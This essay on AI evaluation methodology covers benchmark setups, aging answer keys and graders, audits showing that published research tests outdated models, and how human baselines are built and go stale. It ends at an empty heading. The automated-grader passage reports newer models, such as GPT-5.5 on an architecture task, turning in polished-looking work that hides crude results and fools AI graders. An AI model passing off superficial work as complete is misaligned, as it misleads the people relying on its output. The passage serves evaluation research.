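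Within eight months of the benchmark's release, the best score had risen to 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, which developed the benchmark with Scale Labs, describes the new setup. Models now ran in the coding software that their developers sell, on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional applications, and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent played a demanding client, and the model revised its work until that agent was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its developer charges more for the same amount of text.

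The Center for AI Safety says the critic improved results in practice, so some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is due to the better setup. The figures don't show how much, because all three of the center's new scores are for new models in the new setup, and none shows how Manus would have done with a critic and more money.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's 41.3% result at the "high" effort setting, with safeguards on, and refers readers to a separate technical document for other details of the method. The model also has an "xhigh" setting, which Anthropic used for one of the coding tests, so it may be able to do better than 41.3%.

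The same table lists 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 scored more than 23 points higher than Fable 5.1, despite what looks like a minor version change. Two other leading models completed about half as many projects as Fable 5.2, so it would be a mistake to give 41% as the rate for "AI" in general.

Even the organisations that publish these scores have trouble keeping their descriptions current. A Scale Labs page describes automation as "Near Zero" in a heading, but its table lists Fable 5 at 15.8%. The text under the heading dates the 2.5% figure to the leaderboard's launch, but describes "current agents" as near the minimum score. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a short description of the benchmark, puts current scores "in the low single-digit percentages". A reader in November 2026 who relied on either description would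 have underestimated the best score by a factor of ten or more.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Scores rose even faster on the ARC-AGI tests, which measure how well a system works out unfamiliar rules. Each task in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The error rate fell from 97% to about 4% in 18 months.

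ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small interactive environments, like video games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3*, published when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, reports that people could solve all the environments and that frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

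This is one of the few cases where someone also tested the newer models with the standard setup. If the models in March used that setup too, then newer models raised the score by about 70 points, and adapting the setup added another 30. Anyone who compares the March score with the 100% would credit the newer models with both gains.

The choice of setup also determines which model appears to be ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026), almost 9 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. A table of only each model's best published score would put GPT-6.2 Astra 21 points ahead.

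### How tests age

A benchmark's questions and answers can go out of date even if no new model appears. This happens most directly with factuality benchmarks, which test whether a model gets facts right. For example, an answer key that names a country's leader is correct only until someone else takes office. After that, the benchmark marks a newer model wrong for naming the current leader, while still giving an older model credit for naming the previous one.

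Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benchmarks Age*, studied five popular factuality benchmarks and eight language models from different years. They built a program to look up current facts, then used it to check the answer keys and measure how outdated answers affected the models' scores. They concluded that a considerable portion of the questions were outdated, which made the benchmarks unreliable for testing today's models.

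An outdated answer key can make progress look like decline. If 100 of the answers on a 1,000-question benchmark have changed since its makers wrote the key, a new model that gives the current answer to every question scores 90%. An old model that gives the answers that were correct when the key was written scores 100%. If the makers update the key, the new model scores 100% and the old one 90%, although neither model has changed.

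Automated graders can age too. The human reviewers for the Remote Labor Index are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with an AI agent that opened the work and judged it as a client would. The developers tuned this grader on four earlier models until its combined pass rate was close to the reviewers' 3.3%. They then used it on two newer models:

| Model | Human reviewers | Automated grader |
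|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The grader put models in nearly the right order but made the newer ones look two to three times as successful as they were. One cause is that newer models produce work that looks better than it is. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice, and current agents are weak at using 3D software. The tuning had worked on the earlier models, so evaluators would have to repeat any check against human reviewers for each new generation.

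Other faults are present from the start but are found only later. Some graders reject correct answers because of their format, as happened on GPQA Diamond. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a benchmark where the correct answer to one question was "$5" and the grader marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" as wrong. Such faults affect some models more than others, so correcting them can change the ranking as well as the scores. After one correction, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place.

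The Stanford researchers Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong used statistics to look for such faults. Their method flags questions that an unusually large number of models get wrong, because the answer key may be wrong when even strong models fail. A language model then examines each flagged question and explains what might be wrong with it, and a person makes the final decision. Across nine popular benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had a real fault. That figure doesn't measure how many faulty questions the method missed. About one flagged question in six was sound, so deleting every flagged question without review would remove some that were merely hard.

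Koyejo and Truong want benchmark makers to maintain their tests after publication. Koyejo said the reaction was mixed, because many makers agree that measurements should be more reliable but hesitate to commit to continuous work.

Correcting a test also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, which came from the uncorrected version. In the first version of FrontierMath, an estimated 43% of the problems in the main part were faulty. Suppose that a model can solve half of all sound problems of this kind and gets no credit on faulty ones. It would score about 28% on the old version and 50% on a fully corrected one. Someone who didn't notice that the versions differed could mistake this gap of more than 20 points for an improvement in the model.

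Comparisons within a single table can have the same problem. According to a footnote to Anthropic's table, each lab's scores on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench are based on different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the labs' models. The table also gives two kinds of scores for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders use a fixed list of criteria, but Opus 5.5 leads by 1800 to 1785 on an Elo rating, which measures relative performance.

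## How far published research lags behind current models

Many papers on what AI can do in medicine or law are about models that developers have since replaced. Researchers published at least five audits of this lag in 2026. Four measured the time between a model's release and the paper about it, and one compared the tested model's capability with that of the best model available.

### The Frontier Lag audit

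The largest of these audits, by Gringras and Salahshoor, compared models' capability. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models, and found 112,303 records. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, to read the titles and abstracts, and kept the 18,574 papers that reported a measured result for at least one named model on an applied task. About a third of these were about medicine.

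For each paper, the researchers compared the ECI score of the strongest model tested with that of the strongest model publicly available on the day of the test. If a paper gave no test date, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the day of the model's release if that was later. Across the 12,668 papers they could score this way, the median gap was 10.45 ECI points, and the middle half of the gaps fell between 1.12 and 16.72. About 17% of the papers had tested the strongest model available.

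To put the median paper's 10.45-point gap in context, Gringras and Salahshoor compared four pairs of models one major generation apart, such as Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4. The average difference was 12.29 points, so the median paper was a little less than one generation behind. The four differences ranged from 9.92 to 16.30 points, though, so a generation is only a rough unit. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, which makes the gap equal to about ten months of progress.

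The gap between the models tested and the frontier grew by 4.07 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.75 to 4.45. This is about a third of the frontier's yearly rise, so researchers moved to stronger models, but not fast enough to keep up. The growth was uneven, with a median gap of 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 for 2025 onwards. The 2024 figure is probably low because GPT-4, the model tested most often in those papers, was still close to the frontier at the time of testing. In early 2026, GPT-4o was the most common model and GPT-4 was still second.

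Few papers contained enough detail to work out the gap. Gringras and Salahshoor searched the full text of 4,757 papers for a test date and found that 877 (18.4%) included one. The share was 28% in medicine but only 5% in coding. Of the full texts on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% specified whether it was on.

An estimated 52.5% of abstracts made class-level claims, and the odds of such a claim rose by 23% with each year of publication. Gringras and Salahshoor used 231 papers they had coded by hand to correct this estimate for the extraction model's mistakes. With only one coder's labels, the estimate would have been 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder. Some of these claims may be reasonable, because a conclusion drawn from one weak model is counted the same as one drawn from a broad set of leading models.

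In medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, 8.9% of papers combined a gap of at least 12 points, weak or unreported settings, and a class-level conclusion with no human comparison. The figure rises to 36.8% if a paper needs only a class-level conclusion or a missing human comparison, rather than both.

These numbers come from the September 2026 version of the audit. An earlier version gave a median gap of 10.85 points, growing by 5.53 a year, and attributed about a quarter of the gap to peer review. Gringras and Salahshoor no longer estimate peer review's share, and now say that subtracting a typical publication delay from the gap doesn't give it.

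### How firm the 10-point gap is

Gringras and Salahshoor found that the median gap stayed above zero and kept growing under every delay they tried, and on two other capability scales. The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed delay, because an earlier test date means a comparison with weaker frontier models.

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Growth per year |
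|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

Gringras and Salahshoor chose 180 days because it is close to the median time between submission and publication. But researchers run their tests before they submit, so the true delay for journal articles is probably longer and the true gap smaller. For preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review, 180 days is probably too long, and the true gap is larger than the audit suggests.

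Gringras and Salahshoor could score 746 papers without assuming a test date, because those papers stated it. The median gap among them was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure of 10.45, and the middle half ranged from 0 to 12.63. These papers may not be typical. Researchers who report a test date may also choose their models more carefully, and medical papers report one far more often than coding papers do. The lower figure therefore can't simply replace 10.45, but it is a good reason not to treat "one generation behind" as an established fact.

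In 1,897 of the scored papers, the main model was identified only as "ChatGPT". Gringras and Salahshoor assumed this meant GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early and fairly weak model. When they instead assumed it meant the strongest OpenAI model available in ChatGPT at the time, the overall median fell to 2.21 points. When they left out every paper that mentioned ChatGPT without a version, the median was 7.49 points.

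In a check of 189 papers whose full text named the model, the GPT-3.5 assumption made the gap too large in 119 and never too small. Using the correct models for these papers still left the overall median at 10.45. Assuming a newer model can make the gap too small. Of 75 papers with tests after the release of GPT-4o, 46 had used an older model, so the 2.21 figure is probably too low.

Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers with tier lag, meaning that a stronger model from the same family was already available, and the median shortfall was 12.63 points. This estimate depends on the release date used for GPT-4. In 2,588 of the papers, the comparison is between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart, the most that the definition allows. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, and using that date lowers the median to 8.54 points.

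The two human coders often disagreed about which model was a paper's main one. Their agreement was 0.681, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The plan was to stop and revise the method if agreement fell below 0.80, but the researchers carried on and later replaced the coders' judgement with a fixed rule. Their search found only about 60% of the relevant papers in the two topic areas they checked. The papers it missed seemed, if anything, to be slightly further behind the frontier.

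### Audits that count days

The other four audits measure model age. This avoids guessing the test date, but it treats a weak model and a strong one released on the same day as equally current.

Gabashvili collected 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026, partly from existing reviews and partly from new searches, and counted preprints and journal versions of the same study separately. The newest model in each publication had a median age of 474 days, or 15.6 months. The median was 246 days in 2023, 482 in 2024, 557 in 2025 and 531 in 2026. The 2023 figure is low partly because many of the models were new and had no old versions to test.

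Although the median age levelled off, a growing share of papers were about a model whose developer had released a newer one before the paper appeared. The share was 68.9% in 2023 and 97.0% by 2026.

A delay of the same length matters more when models change faster. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, used 108,514 citing papers to track the use of 62 language models as research tools, for example to classify documents. With each later year of release, models reached their peak use 27% sooner and had a 23% shorter lifespan, defined as the time use stays above half its peak. At that rate, a model released three years after another would have less than half its lifespan ($0.77^3 \approx 0.46$). Trišović left out models whose use was still rising, which could make recent models look more short-lived than they are, but the trend held when she changed the minimum age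 for inclusion. These figures measure how long researchers keep using a model, not how outdated evaluations are.

This lag has been studied most in medical research. Gabashvili reports that *Publishing at the Speed of a Moving Target* (Kim, Landman and Sundaram, 2026) examined 5,343 medical publications and found a median model age of 14.2 months. Newer releases were available for 94% of the publications. Gabashvili's own audit of 1,426 health-related publications also found a median of 14.2 months, even though the two audits chose their papers differently.

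For *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif searched PubMed, an index of medical literature, and found 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026. They could calculate a lag for the 5,775 that named a model with a known release date in the title or abstract. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

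Part of this rise is automatic. If a developer stops updating a model and researchers keep testing it, the model's age grows by one quarter every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that the mean lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter if researchers had kept to the mix of models they used in 2023. It actually grew by 0.329. The share of the increase that researchers avoided by moving to newer models was therefore

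$$1-\frac{0.329}{0.753}\approx 56\%$$

To stop the lag from growing, they would have had to avoid all of it.

The mean lag in this audit was still rising in 2026, while Gabashvili's median fell slightly. Both can be right, because papers about very old models raise the mean much more than the median. Gabashvili's data include more of these papers over time. In the tenth of publications with the oldest models, those models were at least 996 days old in 2025 and at least 1,295 days old in 2026.

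Iacono examined 40 papers and reports from July 2025 to July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each was 281 days, with a range from 11 to 939. In 35 of the 40, at least one of the tested model families already had a newer member. Only seven identified a model precisely enough to show which version the researchers had used. Iacono chose the papers for variety rather than at random, so these counts don't measure how common such problems are in research generally. Iacono did all the coding alone but published it for every paper, so others can check it.

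The following table shows what each audit measured.

| Audit | Publications measured | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras and Salahshoor | 12,668 in several fields | Capability gap to the frontier on the known or assumed test date | Median 10.45 ECI points |
| Gabashvili | 1,845 in several fields | Age of newest model at publication | Median 474 days |
| Kim, Landman and Sundaram | 5,343 in medicine | Age of newest model at publication | Median 14.2 months |
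| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775 in medicine | Time from the latest release of the newest model family named to publication | Mean rose from about 4 to 18 months |
| Iacono | 40 in several fields | Age of newest model at publication | Median 281 days |

A paper can have a small capability gap and a high model age, or the reverse. Suppose a team tests the frontier model on its release day and publishes two years later. Gringras and Salahshoor would record a capability gap of zero if the paper stated its test date, while Gabashvili would record a model age of 730 days. If another team tests a small, weak model on its release day and posts a preprint a week later, the model age is seven days, but the capability gap may be more than ten points.

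### Where the delay builds up

A model's age at publication is the sum of three intervals:

$$
\begin{aligned}
t_{\text{publication}}-t_{\text{release}} ={}& (t_{\text{test}}-t_{\text{release}}) \\
&+(t_{\text{submission}}-t_{\text{test}}) \\
&+(t_{\text{publication}}-t_{\text{submission}})
\end{aligned}
$$

A model gets older before researchers test it, while they analyse the results and write the paper, and while the journal reviews and publishes the paper. Few papers give a test date, so readers usually can't separate the delay before the test from the time spent on analysis and writing. But some journals print the date they received the manuscript, which separates the time spent on review and production from the earlier delays.

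Gabashvili found usable dates for 545 journal articles. The newest model in each article was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a median of 137 more days. In 77% of the articles, more time passed before submission than after it.

Of these articles, 538 were about a model with an identifiable successor. The successor was already out when 398 of them (74%) were submitted and when 494 (92%) were published, so 80.6% of the articles that were behind at publication were already behind at submission. Even if journals had published every manuscript on the day they received it, the median model would still have been about ten months old.

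Most of the difference between the most and least current articles also arises before submission. Within each year, Gabashvili compared the quarter of articles with the oldest models to the quarter with the newest. The average model age at publication differed by 719 days between the two groups, and 606 of those days (84%) came from the time before submission. One article in Iacono's sample came out three days after the journal accepted it, but its newest model was already about 287 days old.

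Gabashvili's figures probably understate the delay that faster peer review could remove. The submission date is when the publishing journal received the article, so if another journal had spent six months reviewing the manuscript before rejecting it, those six months count as time before submission. The dates do not show how often this happened, and only a third of the journal articles had a submission date.

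Preprints avoid the journal's delay, and they tested newer models than journal articles did in every audit that compared the two. In Iacono's sample, the median age of the models was 56 days for preprints and 395 days for journal articles. The journal's delay may not explain the whole gap. Gabashvili compared preprints on the day of posting with journal articles on the day of submission, and the preprints' models were still 109 days newer on average, after adjusting for the year and how the papers were found. In another analysis, which also adjusted for the model tested and several other factors, the type of publication made no significant difference. Some preprints also test old models. In three preprints from Iacono's sample that appeared on the same day in July 2026, the newest models tested were 455 to 722 days old.

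After adjusting for other factors, Gabashvili found no significant link between model age and either human grading or the complexity of the evaluation, so careful work such as expert grading may not explain the delay before submission. The evidence on grading is thin, because Gabashvili could tell who had graded the answers in only 278 of 688 papers. Other possible causes include late adoption of new models, institutional approval and coordination between authors.

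Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that randomised trials tested models 4.6 quarters older than those in other empirical studies. Trials lagged mainly because 62% of them tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families that developers were still updating, there was almost no difference. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials lag more because of the models researchers choose than because of the time needed for approval, recruitment and follow-up.

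The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Only 22 trials tested a family still receiving updates. The measure also hides delays in those trials, because it dates a paper on GPT-4 by the latest GPT-4 release before publication, even if the researchers used a version from a year earlier. And a trial that began with GPT-3.5 in early 2023 and took two years would count as a study of a discontinued family, so slow research would be mistaken for a poor choice of model.

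Cost and access may matter too. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that researchers often use older or smaller models because they can't afford the best ones. A frontier reasoning model at high effort can cost 10 to 100 times as much for the same amount of text as a smaller or non-reasoning model from the same company. This explanation is plausible, but none of the audits tested it, so we don't know how much of the gap would close if researchers had more money for testing. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to repeat their analysis with a frontier made up only of affordable models, but they didn't have the past prices they needed. They had also planned to account for authors' affiliations, as a rough guide to their access, but did not.

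### Negative conclusions and older models

If weak models explain why some papers report that AI fails, those papers should test models further behind the frontier than papers that report success. Gringras and Salahshoor made this prediction before they analysed the data, and the data did not support it. After they adjusted for field, year and journal, the models in papers with negative conclusions were 0.29 points closer to the frontier than those in papers with positive ones. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away, so there may be no difference. A gap of 0.20 points would be less than 2% of a model generation.

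Results for smaller groups of papers were mixed. Negative papers were further behind the frontier in journals (by 0.90 points) and among papers from 2024 (by 0.76 points), but closer to it in preprints (by 1.72 points). Gringras and Salahshoor ran 14 such analyses without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The difference in journals is also small compared with an average model generation, which is 12.29 points.

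The extraction model classified each conclusion as positive or negative, and its agreement with the human-coded labels was 0.723, slightly below the planned minimum of 0.75. Random classification errors would make the two groups look more alike than they are, which could have hidden a real difference. If errors were more common in papers on older models, they could have shifted the result in either direction.

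The result counts against dismissing negative papers as a group for using worse models than positive ones. It does not show that a better model would make no difference, because the papers set different tasks. A strong model may fail at a very hard task in one paper while a weak model succeeds at an easy task in another.

The audit also cannot show that a particular conclusion is false, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments on newer models. Few researchers repeat their own experiments this way. In Iacono's sample, only three of the 40 papers clearly included such a rerun.

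## What a human baseline measures and how it ages

Rerunning an old test on a newer model updates the model's score but not the human baseline. To interpret that baseline, a reader needs to know who took the test and when, how many people there were, what training and pay they received, how much time and which tools they had, and which items they answered. For instance, the 5.1% human error rate on ImageNet came from one practised man in 2014. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should report several of these details, or give a reason if they tested no people.

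A reader also needs to know how the researchers combined several people's answers into one number, since that choice can affect whether the machine does better than the human baseline.

### One machine score, four verdicts

Suppose five people answer a long series of yes-or-no questions and get 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90% right. A specialist gets 97% and a model gets 92%. Whether the model beats "humans" depends on the baseline:

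| Human baseline | Human score | Model's result |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five | 80% | 12 points ahead |
| Best of the five | 90% | 2 points ahead |
| Majority vote of the five | 94.6% | 2.6 points behind |
| Specialist | 97% | 5 points behind |

The majority vote is correct whenever at least three of the five people are correct. It can beat even the best of them, because the others can outvote one person's mistake. The 94.6% assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If they all find the same questions hard, so that each person misses every question a higher scorer misses, the vote scores only 80%, the same as the middle person. Real groups usually fall in between, so the model could score higher or lower than the vote.

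The top score in a group is partly luck, and luck inflates it more in larger groups. If 20 people would each average 80% over many tests, the highest score among them on one 100-question test will typically be about 87%.

Each of these baselines has a use. An employer that would otherwise hire one person should look at the scores of people it could hire. A vote is the better comparison if a panel would otherwise make the decision.

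### "Superhuman" language scores

Researchers mixed these types of baseline in the tests behind early claims that language models had overtaken people. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten English comprehension tasks. The human baseline had fallen to eighth place on the SuperGLUE leaderboard, and the best systems beat it on six of the ten tasks. The table below shows how researchers obtained the human scores on four of the tasks.

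| Task | People tested | Items they answered | How researchers combined the answers | Human score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC (word meanings) | Four annotators | 300 of 1,400 | Average | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| MultiRC (reading) | Four native speakers | All 166 | Majority vote | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | Five paid annotators per item | 500 of 3,000 | Majority vote | 93.6 | 96.0 |
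| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Five online workers per item | 100, about 3% of the test | Majority vote | 89.0 | 92.4 |

The models answered every item. On BoolQ, a human score from 100 items has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the best model's 3.4-point lead could come from the choice of items.

Pay also varied widely. Workers earned $23.75 an hour on BoolQ and five other tasks, but an average of $3.60 on the reading task ReCoRD, where the best model beat the human baseline by 4.7 points. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain part of that lead. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by repeating the task at a higher rate.

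On SQuAD1.1, where the answer is a phrase from a passage, the scoring method probably lowered the human score. Researchers collected at least three people's answers to each question, treated one as the human answer and used the others as the answer key. A person could therefore lose the point by marking a slightly longer phrase than the others did. SQuAD2.0 used a majority vote instead. The best system led people by 8.3 points on SQuAD1.1 and 4.1 on SQuAD2.0, but SQuAD2.0 also added questions with no answer, so the vote may not explain the smaller lead.

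Errors in the answer key can lower people's scores more than machines' scores. Declerck and colleagues point out that a system trained on similar items may learn patterns that lead it to the listed answer even when the text doesn't support it. A person who reads the text carefully doesn't have those patterns to rely on.

These faults weaken the claim that the systems were superhuman, but they don't prove that better-paid people would have won on the full test. The scores are also out of date, since they belong to specialised systems from 2023 or earlier. Declerck and colleagues left ChatGPT out of the comparison because it was still far behind people. It scored 58 on COPA, a reasoning task on which the human baseline was 100.

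Wei and colleagues (2025) address the same problem in *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines*. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite them for the convention that a problem counts as solved once the best system, working alone, beats a human baseline. Under that convention, a weak baseline can lead researchers to drop a problem too early.

For some tests, a human baseline is hard to interpret even when it comes from careful work with well-paid people. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as humour, morality and other people's beliefs. On average, their answers matched the answer key only 69.7% of the time. On a task about recognising supportive language, they matched it 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

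In one item, people rated how supportive the statement "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was. Their average was 69 out of 100, but the answer key labels it unsupportive. A model that reproduced the whole key would seem to beat people by 30 points, even though most people would disagree with some of its answers. Ying and colleagues chose these benchmarks because the subjects are open to judgement, so the 69.7% doesn't apply to tests with clear right answers, such as arithmetic.

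### A sample of ordinary adults

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a standard group of people to test. It divides general intelligence into ten abilities, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools, to an AI system and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each ability, they would report the percentage of people the system outperforms.

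A percentile shows where a system falls in the whole human range, so there is no need to choose between the average person and the best one. It can still mislead when someone combines the ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten as matching at least half of the sample, but few people are above the median on everything. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be ($0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$). People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the true share is higher, but the standard is still well above an average person.

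The sample is a poor guide to specialist work. Suppose one adult in 10,000 has the skill a task requires. A random sample of 1,000 adults would have about a 90% chance of including nobody who has it ($0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90$). A system could outperform the entire sample and still be worse than every specialist. Burnell and colleagues accept that a practical sample won't cover the full range of human ability, and recommend separate tests for any job a system will do.

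### Experts, and the difficulty of getting them back

The gap between models and specialists can be large. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) asked 47 professionals to write 413 business problems from their own experience in Europe, such as a German staffing decision that involves the works council. Two experts graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. An answer solved the problem if it scored at least 3 out of 5 on general quality and met at least 60% of a checklist. Claude Fable 5, the best of six models, solved 56.9% of the problems, while human experts solved 92.4%.

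Nobody gave these problems to a representative sample of adults, but most adults would probably do badly on them. Fable 5 might well reach the 99th percentile of such a sample while still scoring 35 points below the professionals.

The expert score also has weaknesses. It comes from only 33 of the problems, so its margin of error is about 9 points. More importantly, the people who wrote these answers had also written the problems and the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. They had also rewritten each problem, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of its checklist. This probably made the problems harder for models in general, but no one screened them for difficulty to people. A fairer human baseline would use professionals who had never seen the problems, and would probably be below 92.4%.

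Experts have set the standard in other tests as well. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared six models' work on real tasks from Epoch AI with what Epoch expects from its own employees. None of the models met that standard, even though two of them lead Epoch's capabilities index. Epoch can repeat the test as long as it has employees who know the work.

EuroExec would be much harder to repeat. Grading six answers to one problem took about five hours, and the whole evaluation took more than 4,000 hours. Arnal and colleagues write that adding newer models will become less and less feasible without redoing the study, because they will lose access to the experts who took part. Other experts would give different scores, so researchers couldn't simply add a new model's result to the old table. This is already a problem, because Anthropic has released Fable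 5.2 since the study.

An AI judge would be cheaper, but Arnal and colleagues found that it changed the results. When DeepSeek V4-Pro graded the same answers, it gave Fable 5 a quality score of 4.54, compared with 4.14 from the experts, and gave the weakest model 2.72, compared with the experts' 3.04. Scores from this judge would therefore exaggerate the differences between models, and its score for a newer model wouldn't be comparable with the experts' 92.4%.

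A human baseline can also become outdated because the test changes. If the makers correct an error in the answer key, they can rescore the people who took the test, as long as someone kept each person's answers and not just the average score. If the facts have changed, they have to test people again, because those who gave the old answer may well know the new one.

### METR's trial of software developers

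People's working methods change too, and many now use AI. To learn whether AI helps people, researchers need a baseline of similar people working without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports how long software developers took to complete tasks with and without AI in a METR trial between February and June 2025.

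The 16 developers worked on public software projects that averaged more than a million lines of code, and had contributed to them for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The 246 tasks took two hours on average.

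When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked or none at all. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When it didn't, they could still use search engines, some of which rely on AI in the background. The developers reported their own working times, including any changes that reviewers of the code asked for. Becker and colleagues then estimated the effect of AI as

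$$S = \frac{\text{expected time with AI allowed}}{\text{expected time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

with an adjustment for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. A positive value means that AI slowed them down.

The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%, so a task that took an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it. Before the trial, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

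Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting and the experiment that might explain the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six. The evidence on the other ten was mixed, unclear or absent. Lack of practice is a less obvious explanation given that 93% of the developers had used language models before, although only 44% had used Cursor.

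Many of the likely causes were specific to this setting, where developers knew their projects very well and the projects had high standards. Becker and colleagues warned that the result showed neither that AI was useless in other work nor that later models would fail to speed up the same developers. The summary "AI makes programmers 19% slower" leaves out both limits by applying a result about 16 developers using early-2025 tools to programmers in general.

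### The follow-up and the missing baseline

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes why it failed to give a reliable answer. It involved 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects. METR (2026) estimated the effects as follows:

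| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them in the second trial | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers now seemed to work faster with AI, but both intervals from the second trial include zero. Based mostly on what the participants said, METR considers it likely that AI had become more helpful by early 2026. It calls its measurements only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

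The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because the coin flip would have barred them from using AI on about half their tasks. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to work that would take 20 hours without AI.

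For example, suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. The whole list takes 56 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will show no saving.

For this reason, METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. It also believes the bias is limited, because most developers and most tasks seem to have been unaffected. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made the problem worse, so the refusals can't all be due to enthusiasm for AI.

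The measured times were less reliable as well. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long the task had taken. Others left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some also wrote code of different quality depending on whether they could use AI, so a shorter time may not mean the same work got done faster.

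### Later results from METR

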